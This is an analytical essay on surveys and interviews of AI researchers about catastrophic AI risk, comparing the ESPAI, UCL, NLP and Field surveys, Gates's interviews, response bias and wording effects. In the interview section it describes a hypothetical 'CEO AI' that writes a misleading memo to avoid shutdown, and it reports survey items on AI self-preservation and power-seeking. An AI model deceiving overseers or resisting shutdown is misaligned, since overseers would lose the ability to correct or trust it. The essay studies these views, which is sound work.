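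Of the respondents who thought that NLP research would have a good effect on the world in future, 32% also agreed with the catastrophe statement, compared with 60% of those who thought it would not. To explain how people could hold both views, Michael and colleagues suggest that many did not take "plausible" to mean "likely", or that the potential gains seemed large enough to outweigh the risk.

The phrase "decisions made by AI" excludes some disasters, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus, because the terrorist makes the decision. Some respondents objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because everything they do results from human choices about data, design and deployment. Someone with that view could be very worried about AI and still disagree with the statement.

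The phrase "this century" excludes anyone who expects dangerous systems only after 2100. It probably mattered less than the other phrases, since respondents to ESPAI's 2022 round, run that same summer, gave an aggregate date of 2060 for HLMI.

Some respondents commented that the comparison with nuclear war was far too strong and that they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues infer that 36% is an underestimate of how many researchers are seriously concerned about negative effects of AI. They are right, but the additional researchers are not worried about a catastrophe on that scale. In the conference version, Michael and colleagues (2023) add that some respondents found the idea of AI causing a nuclear war ridiculous, because nobody would give it the "big red button". These respondents seem to have read a comparison of severity as a description of the disaster.

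The statement doesn't specify how the catastrophe would come about, so it doesn't test the claim about mismatched objectives. A war would count if it began because an early-warning system mistook a flock of birds for missiles, even if the system had exactly the goal its designers intended. Several comments were about accidents of roughly this kind. A researcher who thinks Russell's argument is nonsense could therefore be among the 36%, while one who accepts every step of the risk argument, but puts the overall chance at 2% and doesn't call that plausible, would be among the 64%.

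Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic because technology already harms them disproportionately. If so, some of the agreement has little to do with machines pursuing the wrong goals.

### A larger survey with fewer relevant statements

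O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London first published their results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and described their methods more fully in a March 2026 paper. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in the categories for AI, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. In the summer of 2024, they emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random. The pool was broader than ESPAI's pool of authors from leading venues, and included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

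Most of the survey covered topics such as training data, regulation and the role of the public. One statement, "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", is relevant to the first claim in the risk argument. Among respondents, 51% agreed or strongly agreed with it, 24% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 25% chose "neither".

The statement is an odd test of that claim. It has no date, so someone who expects AGI in 500 years can agree. But "inevitable" is such a strong word that a researcher who is 90% sure AGI will arrive ought to disagree, and so should one who thinks people could easily build it but might decide not to. As in the NLP survey, respondents had to supply their own definition of AGI.

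Another question covered the overall balance of risks and benefits. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought they were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. These answers are weak evidence of how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, because a researcher can put 5% on human extinction and still expect the benefits to be greater, depending on how they weigh that risk.

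The team also compared these answers with the written ones. About 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable wrote that existential risk or alignment worried them most, compared with 1% of those who did not. Belief in the first step of the argument seems to go with worry about the later ones, although the great majority of those who expected AGI wrote about something else.

The often-repeated figure of 3% for existential risk depends on how the team sorted the written answers. "Existential risk" (3.4%) was one of about fifty categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) was a separate one, and included a worry about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it "is aligned with our interests". Other categories covered advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). An answer could be in up to three categories, so between 4% and 12% of answers were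 in at least one of these five. The upper end would exceed the 10.6% for malicious use, the largest single category. Not all of these answers are about catastrophe, but the 3% figure leaves out several that are close to the risk argument.

### The dispute over methods

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ that the London survey's methods were worse than ESPAI's in most of the ways that matter, although it had 53% more respondents than ESPAI's 2023 round. She puts its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. She also writes that the team reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, was not transparent about how it chose its population, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys.

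In the 2026 paper, O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6%. Their own counts explain the disagreement:

| Stage | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

Neither 4% nor 7.6% makes for a fair comparison with ESPAI's 15%, which counts everyone who answered at least one question. Grace's figure leaves out people who completed the London survey but whom the team excluded, while the team's own figure includes people who started and gave up. The best match is probably between those who finished. That was 5.3% in London and about 14% for ESPAI, so Grace is right that ESPAI did much better, though by a smaller factor than her figures suggest. (ESPAI's rate also counts only working email addresses, whereas the London rate covers the whole mailing list.)

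The 2026 paper addresses some of her other points. It explains how the team built its list of researchers and says the analysis covered only people who completed the survey and ticked "yes" on a consent form. The consent rule presumably accounts for the missing fifth, which would be a much better reason for excluding people than their answers. But the paper does not compare respondents with non-respondents. The team sent two reminders, offered no payment, and acknowledges that there was probably some self-selection. O'Donovan and colleagues mention Grace's criticism only in a footnote, where they call it interesting but do not answer it.

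They argue that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also argue that asking for probabilities reveals very little about diversity or uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. It's reasonable to doubt that researchers can forecast extinction, but the rest of the criticism is hard to accept. ESPAI's 2023 respondents also rated eleven concerns, from deepfakes to inequality, and could add their own. A probability is also a direct way to express uncertainty. The London respondents could show how strongly they agreed that AGI is inevitable, but not how likely they thought it was.

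### How the same beliefs can produce opposite headlines

A yes-or-no format can hide large differences between respondents, as ESPAI's 2023 answers about loss of control show. Grace and colleagues reported that the median chance given for extinction or severe disempowerment through loss of control was 10%, and that the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points. Since the 25th percentile cannot be above the median, the 75th percentile is at most 39%, so at least three quarters of respondents answered 39% or less.

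Suppose the same 661 people had to agree or disagree that loss of control "will probably" lead to such a disaster. If they answered consistently with the probabilities they gave, at least 75% would disagree, and a newspaper could report that AI researchers overwhelmingly reject the idea. But 51% of them gave the disaster a chance of 10% or more, so a narrow majority would agree with the statement "there is at least a 10% chance of such a disaster".

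Something similar happens with the five-point question about an intelligence explosion. In 2023, 29% of respondents chose a band above the middle one and 47% chose a band below it. If everyone had to take sides and those in the middle split equally, the result would be 41% for and 59% against. That would look like rejection, even though 77% of the same respondents chose a band above the lowest one, which ended at 20%.

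The word "plausible" in the NLP statement is meant to include people who think a catastrophe is possible but unlikely. Nobody knows what probability the word stood for, so the 36% can't be converted into a degree of belief. The figure is close to the 38% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. The two groups might be about equally worried, but the match could easily be a coincidence because the outcomes, the dates and the people were all different.

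A four-point scale shows something about how strongly respondents hold their opinions, but combining the answers into totals discards this information. In the NLP survey, 30% agreed that funding and jobs in their field would fall by at least half within ten years, but only 7% chose "agree" rather than "weakly agree". Even the full scale is ambiguous for the catastrophe statement, because respondents who chose "weakly agree" might have been unsure whether a 3% chance counts as plausible, or might have had no firm idea what the chance was.

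The percentage who agree also depends on whether a survey offers a neutral answer. Michael and colleagues calculated their percentages only from people who took a side. Calculated the same way, the London result for "AGI is inevitable" would be 68% instead of 51%.

Probabilities can mislead too, because people who rarely use them may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". Grace doubts that this explains the extinction results, because someone whose real estimate was one in a million, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would more naturally enter 0 or 1. And if 5% meant almost nothing, it would be unclear what the many people who entered 10% or 50% meant. This is a good argument against very large errors, but it doesn't rule out people writing 5% when, on reflection, they would have said 2%.

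## Which objections researchers give when the argument is put to them

Large surveys record how many researchers reject a claim but rarely record why. Two smaller studies give more of the reasons. One is a set of interviews from 2022, and the other is a later survey that used objections from those interviews as its statements.

### Ninety-seven conversations

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT launched. Each interview was held on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of the researchers came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were outside recommendations. They were generally more senior, and Gates thought their opinions about safety were especially worth hearing.

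Gates recruited people with cold emails that offered payment and mentioned the "benefits and risks of AI" as a topic, but not AI safety. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% replied, and that those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk, help or earn some money. This response rate is far below ESPAI's 17% in the same year, but friendliness has no obvious connection with opinions about AI risk. The 97 interviewees were mostly men in universities, their median age was about 30, and 57 of them worked in the United States.

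The interviews began with general questions, such as what excited and worried people about AI. Gates then presented three claims from the risk argument, one at a time:

1. **General AI.** Gates described systems that might be able to replace all current human jobs, including a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI". Would they ever exist, and if so, when?
2. **Alignment.** Gates imagined telling the CEO AI to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, and explained that such wishes are hard to turn into mathematics. Interviewees then judged the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, "and this is dangerous".
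3. **Resisting shutdown.** In this example, the CEO AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs human approval, so it writes a one-page memo that leaves out some of the information. Interviewees judged the claim that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals, and that this is dangerous.

The shutdown claim covers much of the argument about power-seeking, but it leaves out acquiring money or computers. Both this claim and the alignment claim combine a technical point with a claim of danger, so an interviewee could accept the technical point and still reject the danger.

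### How many accepted each claim

| Claim | Interviewees with an answer | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI will exist | 96 | 73 | 30 |
| Alignment | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| Resisting shutdown | 91 | 55 | 51 |

Some people appear in both of the last two columns, because they changed their minds or argued both sides. The analysis counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, which gives 58% acceptance for alignment and 60% for resisting shutdown. If it had counted anyone who ever called an argument invalid as rejecting it, acceptance would have been at most 39% and 44%. The interviews therefore show that opinion was split, but not whether a majority agreed with either claim.

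The coding was also fairly rough. One person read the transcripts and attached most of the tags, such as "valid" or "will have human oversight", and could see who had said what. Gates helped and made occasional corrections but did not check every tag. During the interviews, Gates skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested, but nearly everyone answered the three main ones.

Of the 73 who said that general AI would exist, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% in more than 200 years, and 28% gave a very wide range. Some gave more than one answer. So about a quarter of all 97 interviewees said it would come within 50 years. That seems late compared with the aggregate date of 2060 for HLMI in ESPAI's 2022 round, but the two results may be compatible, because someone who says "maybe a hundred years" in conversation might still give a 30% chance of it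 happening within forty.

Researchers who thought general AI would never exist most often said they couldn't see current progress leading to it. But nine of the 30 who said "never" also gave a date for its arrival. A check of four of these transcripts found that the date came later in the conversation, which suggests that discussing the question changed their minds.

### What the objections were

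Five replies to the alignment argument were common:

- People will solve these problems in the normal course of developing AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too.
- Developers will test systems and add safeguards before using them in the real world.
- Designers will not choose an objective that causes the problem.
- Alignment doesn't need to be perfect.

In most of these replies, researchers deny the danger without disputing the technical claim. An interviewee who says that alignment needn't be perfect more or less grants that it won't be, and one who trusts testing can accept that the first version of a system will do the wrong thing.

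The reply about testing depends on the answer to the shutdown claim. Testing works well for faults that show up in tests, but the CEO AI in Gates's example writes a misleading memo because a person will check it. Anyone who relies on tests must either doubt that systems will behave this way or expect the tests to catch them when they do. The first reply, that ordinary development will solve the problem, has the same weakness, though it is hard to assess because the tag covered very mixed answers.

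The comparison with humans is partly persuasive. Chief executives often want different things from shareholders, and companies manage this through contracts, audits and dismissal. But these methods work partly because an executive is one person with ordinary abilities, whom a board can replace. The shutdown claim is about whether they would work on a much more capable system.

Interviewees who rejected the shutdown claim most often said that designers would not give a system an objective that led it to resist shutdown, or that humans or other AI systems would oversee it. Gates had explained that the incentive to resist needs no built-in survival drive, since a system that is switched off can't finish its task. So besides leaving out such a drive, designers would have to penalise resistance successfully or build systems that don't pursue outcomes in this way. It is reasonable to hope they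 will manage this, since they can score a system on its actions instead of on outcomes.

Seventeen people said that misuse of AI worried them more than misalignment, and 11 said that AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Someone could hold these opinions about priorities and still accept every step of the argument.

Opinions also seemed to vary by subfield. About 57% of computer vision researchers never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 30% of those in reinforcement learning, where researchers train systems by rewarding them. Perhaps reinforcement learning researchers have seen more rewards go wrong because they design them. But each group had only about 19 people, and in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates calls the subfield data chaotic and distrusts most of it.

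Interviewees who accepted the alignment argument were little more interested in working on alignment than those who didn't. Of the fifty who answered both questions, 68% of those who accepted the argument were not interested in alignment research, compared with 69% of those who didn't accept it. The second figure is probably too low, because Gates tended not to ask sceptics about working on alignment, to avoid frustrating them. Those who were not interested said they had other priorities and skills, or would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Almost all of those who were interested said they needed to learn more, or wanted a more specific research question or some incentive. ESPAI respondents rate Russell's problem as important but no more valuable to work on than other problems. One explanation, which these answers support, is that they don't see what they could do about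 it.

### Nine statements drawn from the interviews

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts, then rewrote the top nine as survey statements. Some statements express the objection, and others express the view it opposes.

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. Field also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the survey. Academics made up 66.3% of respondents, people in industry 16.3%, safety researchers 9.3% and others 8.1%. These percentages match whole numbers of people out of 86 (57, 14, 8 and 7) but not out of 111, and about 86 people reached the last part of the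 survey.

The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists. The table shows the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement, and the average answer in each of three groups on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Statement, slightly shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
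| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
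| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

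(The averages for safety researchers are all whole numbers of sevenths, so they must come from seven people. They show what a handful of fellows thought, not what the field of AI safety thinks.)

No objection had majority support. The most widespread doubt may be about methods, since only 27% agreed that existing paradigms can produce AGI. The 42% who thought AGI was too far away to worry about is probably the most outdated figure in the table, because forecasts now predict AGI much sooner than they did then.

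At least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, since a researcher who puts the risk at 3% could find that alarming and still think the most vocal people exaggerate it. The statement about concern also doesn't mention misalignment, so someone worried only about engineered viruses could agree with it.

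The 51% for self-preservation is surprisingly high, given that ESPAI respondents mostly thought it unlikely that any leading system would take actions to attain power by 2043. Field's statement covers "sufficiently advanced" systems and has no date, although it sounds stronger because its wording is that such drives *will* emerge spontaneously. Some ESPAI respondents may have doubted that systems would seek power by 2043 more than they doubted that systems would develop the tendency at all.

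### A tool or an agent

Field argues that AI experts broadly see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Those who think future AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated, and to want AGI sooner. Those who expect self-preservation drives to emerge tend to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and to prefer more caution.

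The correlations are good evidence that these opinions go together, which ESPAI's published totals can't show, but weaker evidence that there are two kinds of expert. Field connected pairs of answers with a correlation of at least 0.25, and this method would produce the same pattern if opinion varied smoothly from one end to the other, with most people in the middle. Testing for two groups would require sorting the respondents by their answers and checking whether the middle is empty.

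### Do sceptics just know less?

Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms:

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|
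| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (controlling and evaluating systems as they become more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence (most goals give a reason to seek power) | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

At least 37% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

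People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. More respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge (51%) than knew even a little about instrumental convergence (37%), although such drives are a large part of that concept. And 41% did not know even a little about Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning textbooks, so specialists evidently can work without knowing many of their field's terms.

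Familiarity with AI safety concepts is modestly linked to concern about AI risk. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among people who knew instrumental convergence fairly well, 29% agreed that AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest, but chance could easily produce this gap because the better-informed group had only about 20 people.

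Recruitment probably explains part of this. Field deliberately invited safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried about AI, and even seven of them can affect the results. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point scale for instrumental convergence, and the standard deviation of the scores was 1.4, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.15, most of the −0.23. A standard deviation of 1.4 roughly fits the published distribution. Recruitment explains less of the gap on turning AIs off. The seven averaged 1.29 on that statement, so none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, still well below 41%.

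Other studies found a similar link without recruiting many safety researchers. ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave higher probabilities of extinction than those who had thought about it little. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, which reanalyses ESPAI data, found that respondents who had thought extensively about HLMI were more sympathetic to alignment research. In Gates's interviews, roughly 63% of those who had already heard of AI alignment accepted the alignment argument at some point, compared with 54% of those who hadn't. That gap is small, and much of it could be due to the five recommended researchers, who had thought about alignment more than most.

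If knowledge causes concern, telling people about the arguments should make them more worried. Field tested this by randomly giving each respondent one of four texts. One was the Russell comment from which ESPAI takes its passage, and another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase could have been due to chance. With 87 people spread over four texts, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and reading a short passage is a poor substitute for years of familiarity with the arguments. An hour of conversation may change people's beliefs more than a short text does. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that of the 82 interviewees who replied to Gates five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. But Gates did not ask in which direction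 their beliefs had changed, and some may have become more confident in their objections.

The interviews are also evidence against the idea that sceptics mostly haven't heard the arguments. Gates explained the alignment problem to everyone, and 40 of the 95 people with an answer never called the argument valid. They gave reasons, some of them good. Of the 55 who did accept it, 30 had not previously heard of AI alignment. Someone who shares Field's view could reply that researchers have published answers to the common objections, and that an interviewee can't learn them all in an hour. That may be true, but neither study tested whether those answers would win over sceptics in a longer discussion.

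Concern could equally lead to knowledge. Researchers who find the risk plausible have more reason to read about it, and so to come across terms like "instrumental convergence", than those who find it silly. A survey of doctors would probably find that those who know the most homeopathic terms are the least sceptical of homeopathy, but that wouldn't show that the other doctors need more education in it. AI safety has much better arguments than homeopathy, but a correlation between knowledge and concern can't show that. A better test would randomly assign researchers to a proper course on AI safety, taught by people on both sides, and compare their opinions with those of researchers still waiting to take it.

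### Concern as a misunderstanding

Many researchers have their own theory about ignorance, which is that the worried people are the ones who don't understand AI. ESPAI asks to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research". Grace and colleagues report these answers, which in 2023 came from 671 people:

| Due to misunderstandings | 2022 | 2023 |
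|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely | 11% | 11% |
| To a large extent | 48% | 44% |
| Somewhat | 25% | 29% |
| Not much | 14% | 15% |
| Hardly at all | 3% | 2% |

More than half chose one of the top two answers in both years, and the launch of ChatGPT in between made little difference.

In 2016, AI Impacts also asked what the most important misunderstandings were. One person sorted the 74 written answers into categories and another checked the result. An answer could fall into more than one category.

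| Misunderstanding that respondents described | Answers |
|---|---|
| Underestimating how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress | 13 |
| Thinking AI will control us or come into conflict with us | 11 |
| Overestimating the state of the art in other ways | 10 |
| Underestimating the distance from general, open-ended abilities | 9 |
| Expecting humans to become obsolete | 7 |
| Taking too much from fiction | 7 |
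| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
| Expecting sudden or surprising events | 5 |
| Thinking AI will go outside its programming | 5 |
| Taking too much from poor reporting | 5 |
| Wrongly equating intelligence with something else | 4 |
| Other ignorance of AI | 4 |
| Underestimating systemic social risks | 2 |
| Overestimating the distance to strong AI | 2 |
| Something else | 12 |

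The largest group of complaints is about how advanced AI is, and only some of the others contradict the risk argument. The 11 people who objected to the idea of AI in control or in conflict with humans may well have rejected the claims about power-seeking and loss of control, and the five who objected to sudden events may have doubted an intelligence explosion. In four answers, the complaint was that people worry too little, either because they overlook social risks or because they think strong AI is further away than it is. Some of Field's respondents said something similar when asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly".

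Researchers can put much of the concern about AI down to misunderstanding and still think Russell's problem is important. In the same 2023 survey, 86% called it at least moderately important. A different random group answered each question, but if the groups were alike, at least 41% of researchers would have given both answers. The question about misunderstandings refers to "people", which many respondents probably took to mean the general public, and to "future risks", which could include anything from lost jobs to robot armies. Russell starts his passage by dismissing the fear of "spooky emergent consciousness", so a respondent who thinks the public gets its fears from films about sentient robots agrees with him on that point.

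The same goes for the five people who complained about the idea that AI will go outside its programming. In Russell's argument, the danger is that a system does exactly what its objective specifies, so a researcher could find the popular fear absurd and Russell's version of it serious. Someone who worries about AI only because of a film has misunderstood the research but could still be right by accident, so the misunderstanding isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

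## What the answers can and cannot show when put together

Accepting the whole risk argument means accepting several claims at once, but ESPAI's published results only give the share of researchers who accept each claim separately. If about half accept one claim and about half accept another, the share who accept both could be much lower than half.

### How many people hold two views at once

In 2023, 54% of respondents told AI Impacts that Russell's problem was very important or among the most important in the field, and 53% gave the intelligence explosion argument at least an "about even chance". If both figures held for the same 100 researchers, between 7 and 53 of them would hold both views. The overlap would be 53 if everyone who gave the explosion argument at least an even chance also thought Russell's problem at least very important. It would be 7 if all 46 researchers who didn't think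 so were among those 53.

Since 53% of researchers accept the explosion argument and 54% think Russell's problem is very important, the share who hold both views is between 7% and 53%. If the two opinions were unrelated, it would be about 29% (54% of 53%). So a majority can accept each claim even if 93% of researchers reject at least one of them. The 7% figure is uncertain by about six points either way, because only 299 people judged the explosion argument.

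The range also depends on what counts as accepting a claim. The 53% includes 24% who chose "about even chance", and it's debatable whether those respondents accept the argument.

| Lowest answers that count as acceptance | Russell | Explosion | Fewest who accept both | If unrelated | Most who accept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Moderately important" and "unlikely" (21–40%) | 86% | 77% | 63% | 66% | 77% |
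| "Very important" and "about even chance" | 54% | 53% | 7% | 29% | 53% |
| "Very important" and "likely" | 54% | 29% | 0% | 16% | 29% |

The first row has a narrow range, but only because it counts people who think an explosion unlikely.

The more claims an argument has, the less the separate answers show about how many researchers accept all of them. If 80% of researchers accepted each of six claims, the share accepting all six could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It would be 80% if the same researchers rejected every claim, about 26% if opinions on the six claims were unrelated, and zero if a different 20% rejected each of the first five.

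### What the released data could add

AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers from 2023, so anyone can count how many people gave both answers. About 140 people should have judged both arguments, and because the software chose them at random, they are a fair sample of everyone who took the survey. If 29% of them gave both answers, the margin of error would be seven to eight points either way, which would cut the range of possible figures from 46 points to about 15.

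Until someone counts how many respondents accept both claims, the best guess is probably a little above 29%, since people who worry about one part of the argument tend to worry about others. If the correlation between accepting one claim and accepting the other were 0.3, for example, 36% would accept both. But the correlation could be weaker. A Slate Star Codex post about the 2016 survey mentioned earlier research in which short timelines and high estimates of risk were "only modestly correlated".

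AI Impacts also calculated correlations in 2016 among people who had answered more than one of the three explosion questions. These correlations can show whether people who accept the explosion argument also forecast very fast progress after HLMI, which would be a good test of how respondents understood the word "could". They can't show whether the same people accept Russell's argument. Researchers can't repeat the test with the 2023 data, because each respondent saw only one of the three questions.

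The data are much less useful for the argument as a whole. Four of the questions cover the explosion argument, Russell's argument, power-seeking by 2043 and disaster through loss of control. If the software assigned these questions independently, only about eight of the 2,778 respondents answered all four. If any two were alternatives at the same stage of the survey, nobody did. To find out how many researchers accept the whole argument, AI Impacts would have to ask the same group every question.

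### Shares of people and one person's probabilities

Multiplying 54% by 53% gives the share of respondents who hold both opinions, if the two opinions are unrelated. This differs from multiplying one researcher's probabilities for successive steps of the argument, which gives that researcher's probability for the conclusion.

Suppose every researcher gives an intelligence explosion a 50% chance, and gives a catastrophe a 50% chance if there is an explosion. A survey that counted anyone who gave a step at least a 50% chance as accepting it would find 100% agreement on both steps. Yet each researcher's answers imply only a 25% chance of an explosion followed by a catastrophe.

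Multiplying a group's average probabilities for each step doesn't reliably give its average probability for all the steps together. Say one researcher gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the first researcher's probability for both steps is 81% and the second's is 1%, so their average is 41%. ESPAI's medians for different steps also come from different groups of people, and most of the questions don't tell respondents to assume the earlier steps, so multiplying the medians wouldn't reliably give the respondents' view of the whole argument.

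### Who answered

These figures describe only the people who took the survey, and 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to take part, the figures would overstate support for every premise.

Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the invitation vague, paying $50, announcing the survey in advance and sending at least four reminders. But the invitation linked to earlier rounds and named AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn, so a curious recipient could have worked out that some questions would be about risk.

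Of the 2,778 respondents, 95% finished the survey. Another 492 people opened it but answered nothing. They could see at most three pages of questions before having to answer one, and only the third page mentioned human extinction. About 15,000 people, 82% of those with working addresses, never opened the survey, so the questions can't have put them off. Any serious bias must therefore come mostly from how people reacted to the invitation or from what they already knew about the survey.

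The 2022 round had a much worse completion rate, with only 73% of respondents finishing. If less worried respondents gave up more often, answers to the later questions in that round would overstate how worried researchers were. This might help explain why the share who called Russell's problem among the most important in the field fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2023. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the possibility is a good reason not to read much into small changes between those two years.

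For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Besides the shortage of people from industry, they found that women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps probably matter little for the results. Women made up only about a tenth of either group. If they were 10% of the people invited but 7% of respondents, and their support for some claim differed from men's by 20 points, the overall figure would be off by 0.6 points. Highly cited researchers had much the same opinions as everyone else. Among those with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave "extremely bad" outcomes from HLMI a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was 48%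 among people who had spent at least 20 years in their field, so experience may make some difference. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier and gave a higher median for extinction, 10% instead of 5%, so more answers from Asia would probably have made the results slightly more alarming.

People who answered a survey can be compared with those who didn't only on public information, such as age, sex and citation count. Two professors who match on all three can still disagree completely about AI risk, and the one who finds the subject silly may be the one who doesn't respond.

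### Grace's replies about self-selection

In her AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025, Katja Grace agrees that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but argues that they are too few to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and she treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.

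That limit also helps with the premise questions. Even if everyone in the 10.3% called Russell's problem very important, removing them would lower the figure from 54% to about 49%. By the same calculation, the 53% for the explosion argument would fall to about 48%. So a small group of enthusiasts cannot have produced these results alone.

Grace also reports that the organisations named on the invitation seemed to make no systematic difference to response rates. In 2022 she tried several combinations of names and logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, which is well known for its warnings about AI. The logo combinations all got response rates of 8–9% before the later reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

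Some people do refuse because of their opinions, as Thomas Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts gave tens of thousands of non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined, and only 12 used it. Two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or long-term risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve volunteers can't show how common this is, particularly since people with a complaint are more likely to use such a link.

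Grace's best argument is about respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of very advanced AI. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because of a strong fear of AI, yet their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as the overall median. This is good evidence that people with a strong fear of AI did not produce the overall figure. It is weaker evidence about the premises, because Grace doesn't give this group's answers to the questions about Russell's argument or an intelligence explosion. A median of 5% is also unlikely to change when so many people answer exactly 5%, whereas a percentage of respondents, such as 54%, changes whenever the mix of respondents does.

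A moderate bias spread across the whole field would be much harder to detect than a few enthusiasts. Suppose people who think Russell's problem very important were twice as likely to respond as people who don't. Correcting for that would mean halving the 54 in every 100 respondents who think so and keeping the other 46, so the true share among everyone invited would be 27 out of 73, or 37%. The evidence doesn't rule out a bias that large, though there is no particular reason to believe in one, and the $50 payment gave people with a low opinion of AI risk a reason to respond too.

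Bias is a smaller problem for the long-term trends. The share who called work on Russell's problem less valuable than other work fell from 63% in 2016 to 30% in 2023, and bias can't explain that drop if it was about the same in each round.

### How much the wording matters

Wording has made more difference to ESPAI's results than anything AI Impacts found about who responded. The largest known effect is the 69-year gap between the dates for HLMI (2047) and for the automation of all occupations (2116), which is about five times the change in the HLMI date between the 2016 and 2023 surveys.

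In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why people give later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may assume that automating an occupation means employers have adopted the machines, despite instructions not to. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupations group gave a date for all occupations, they also had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may make early dates seem less likely.

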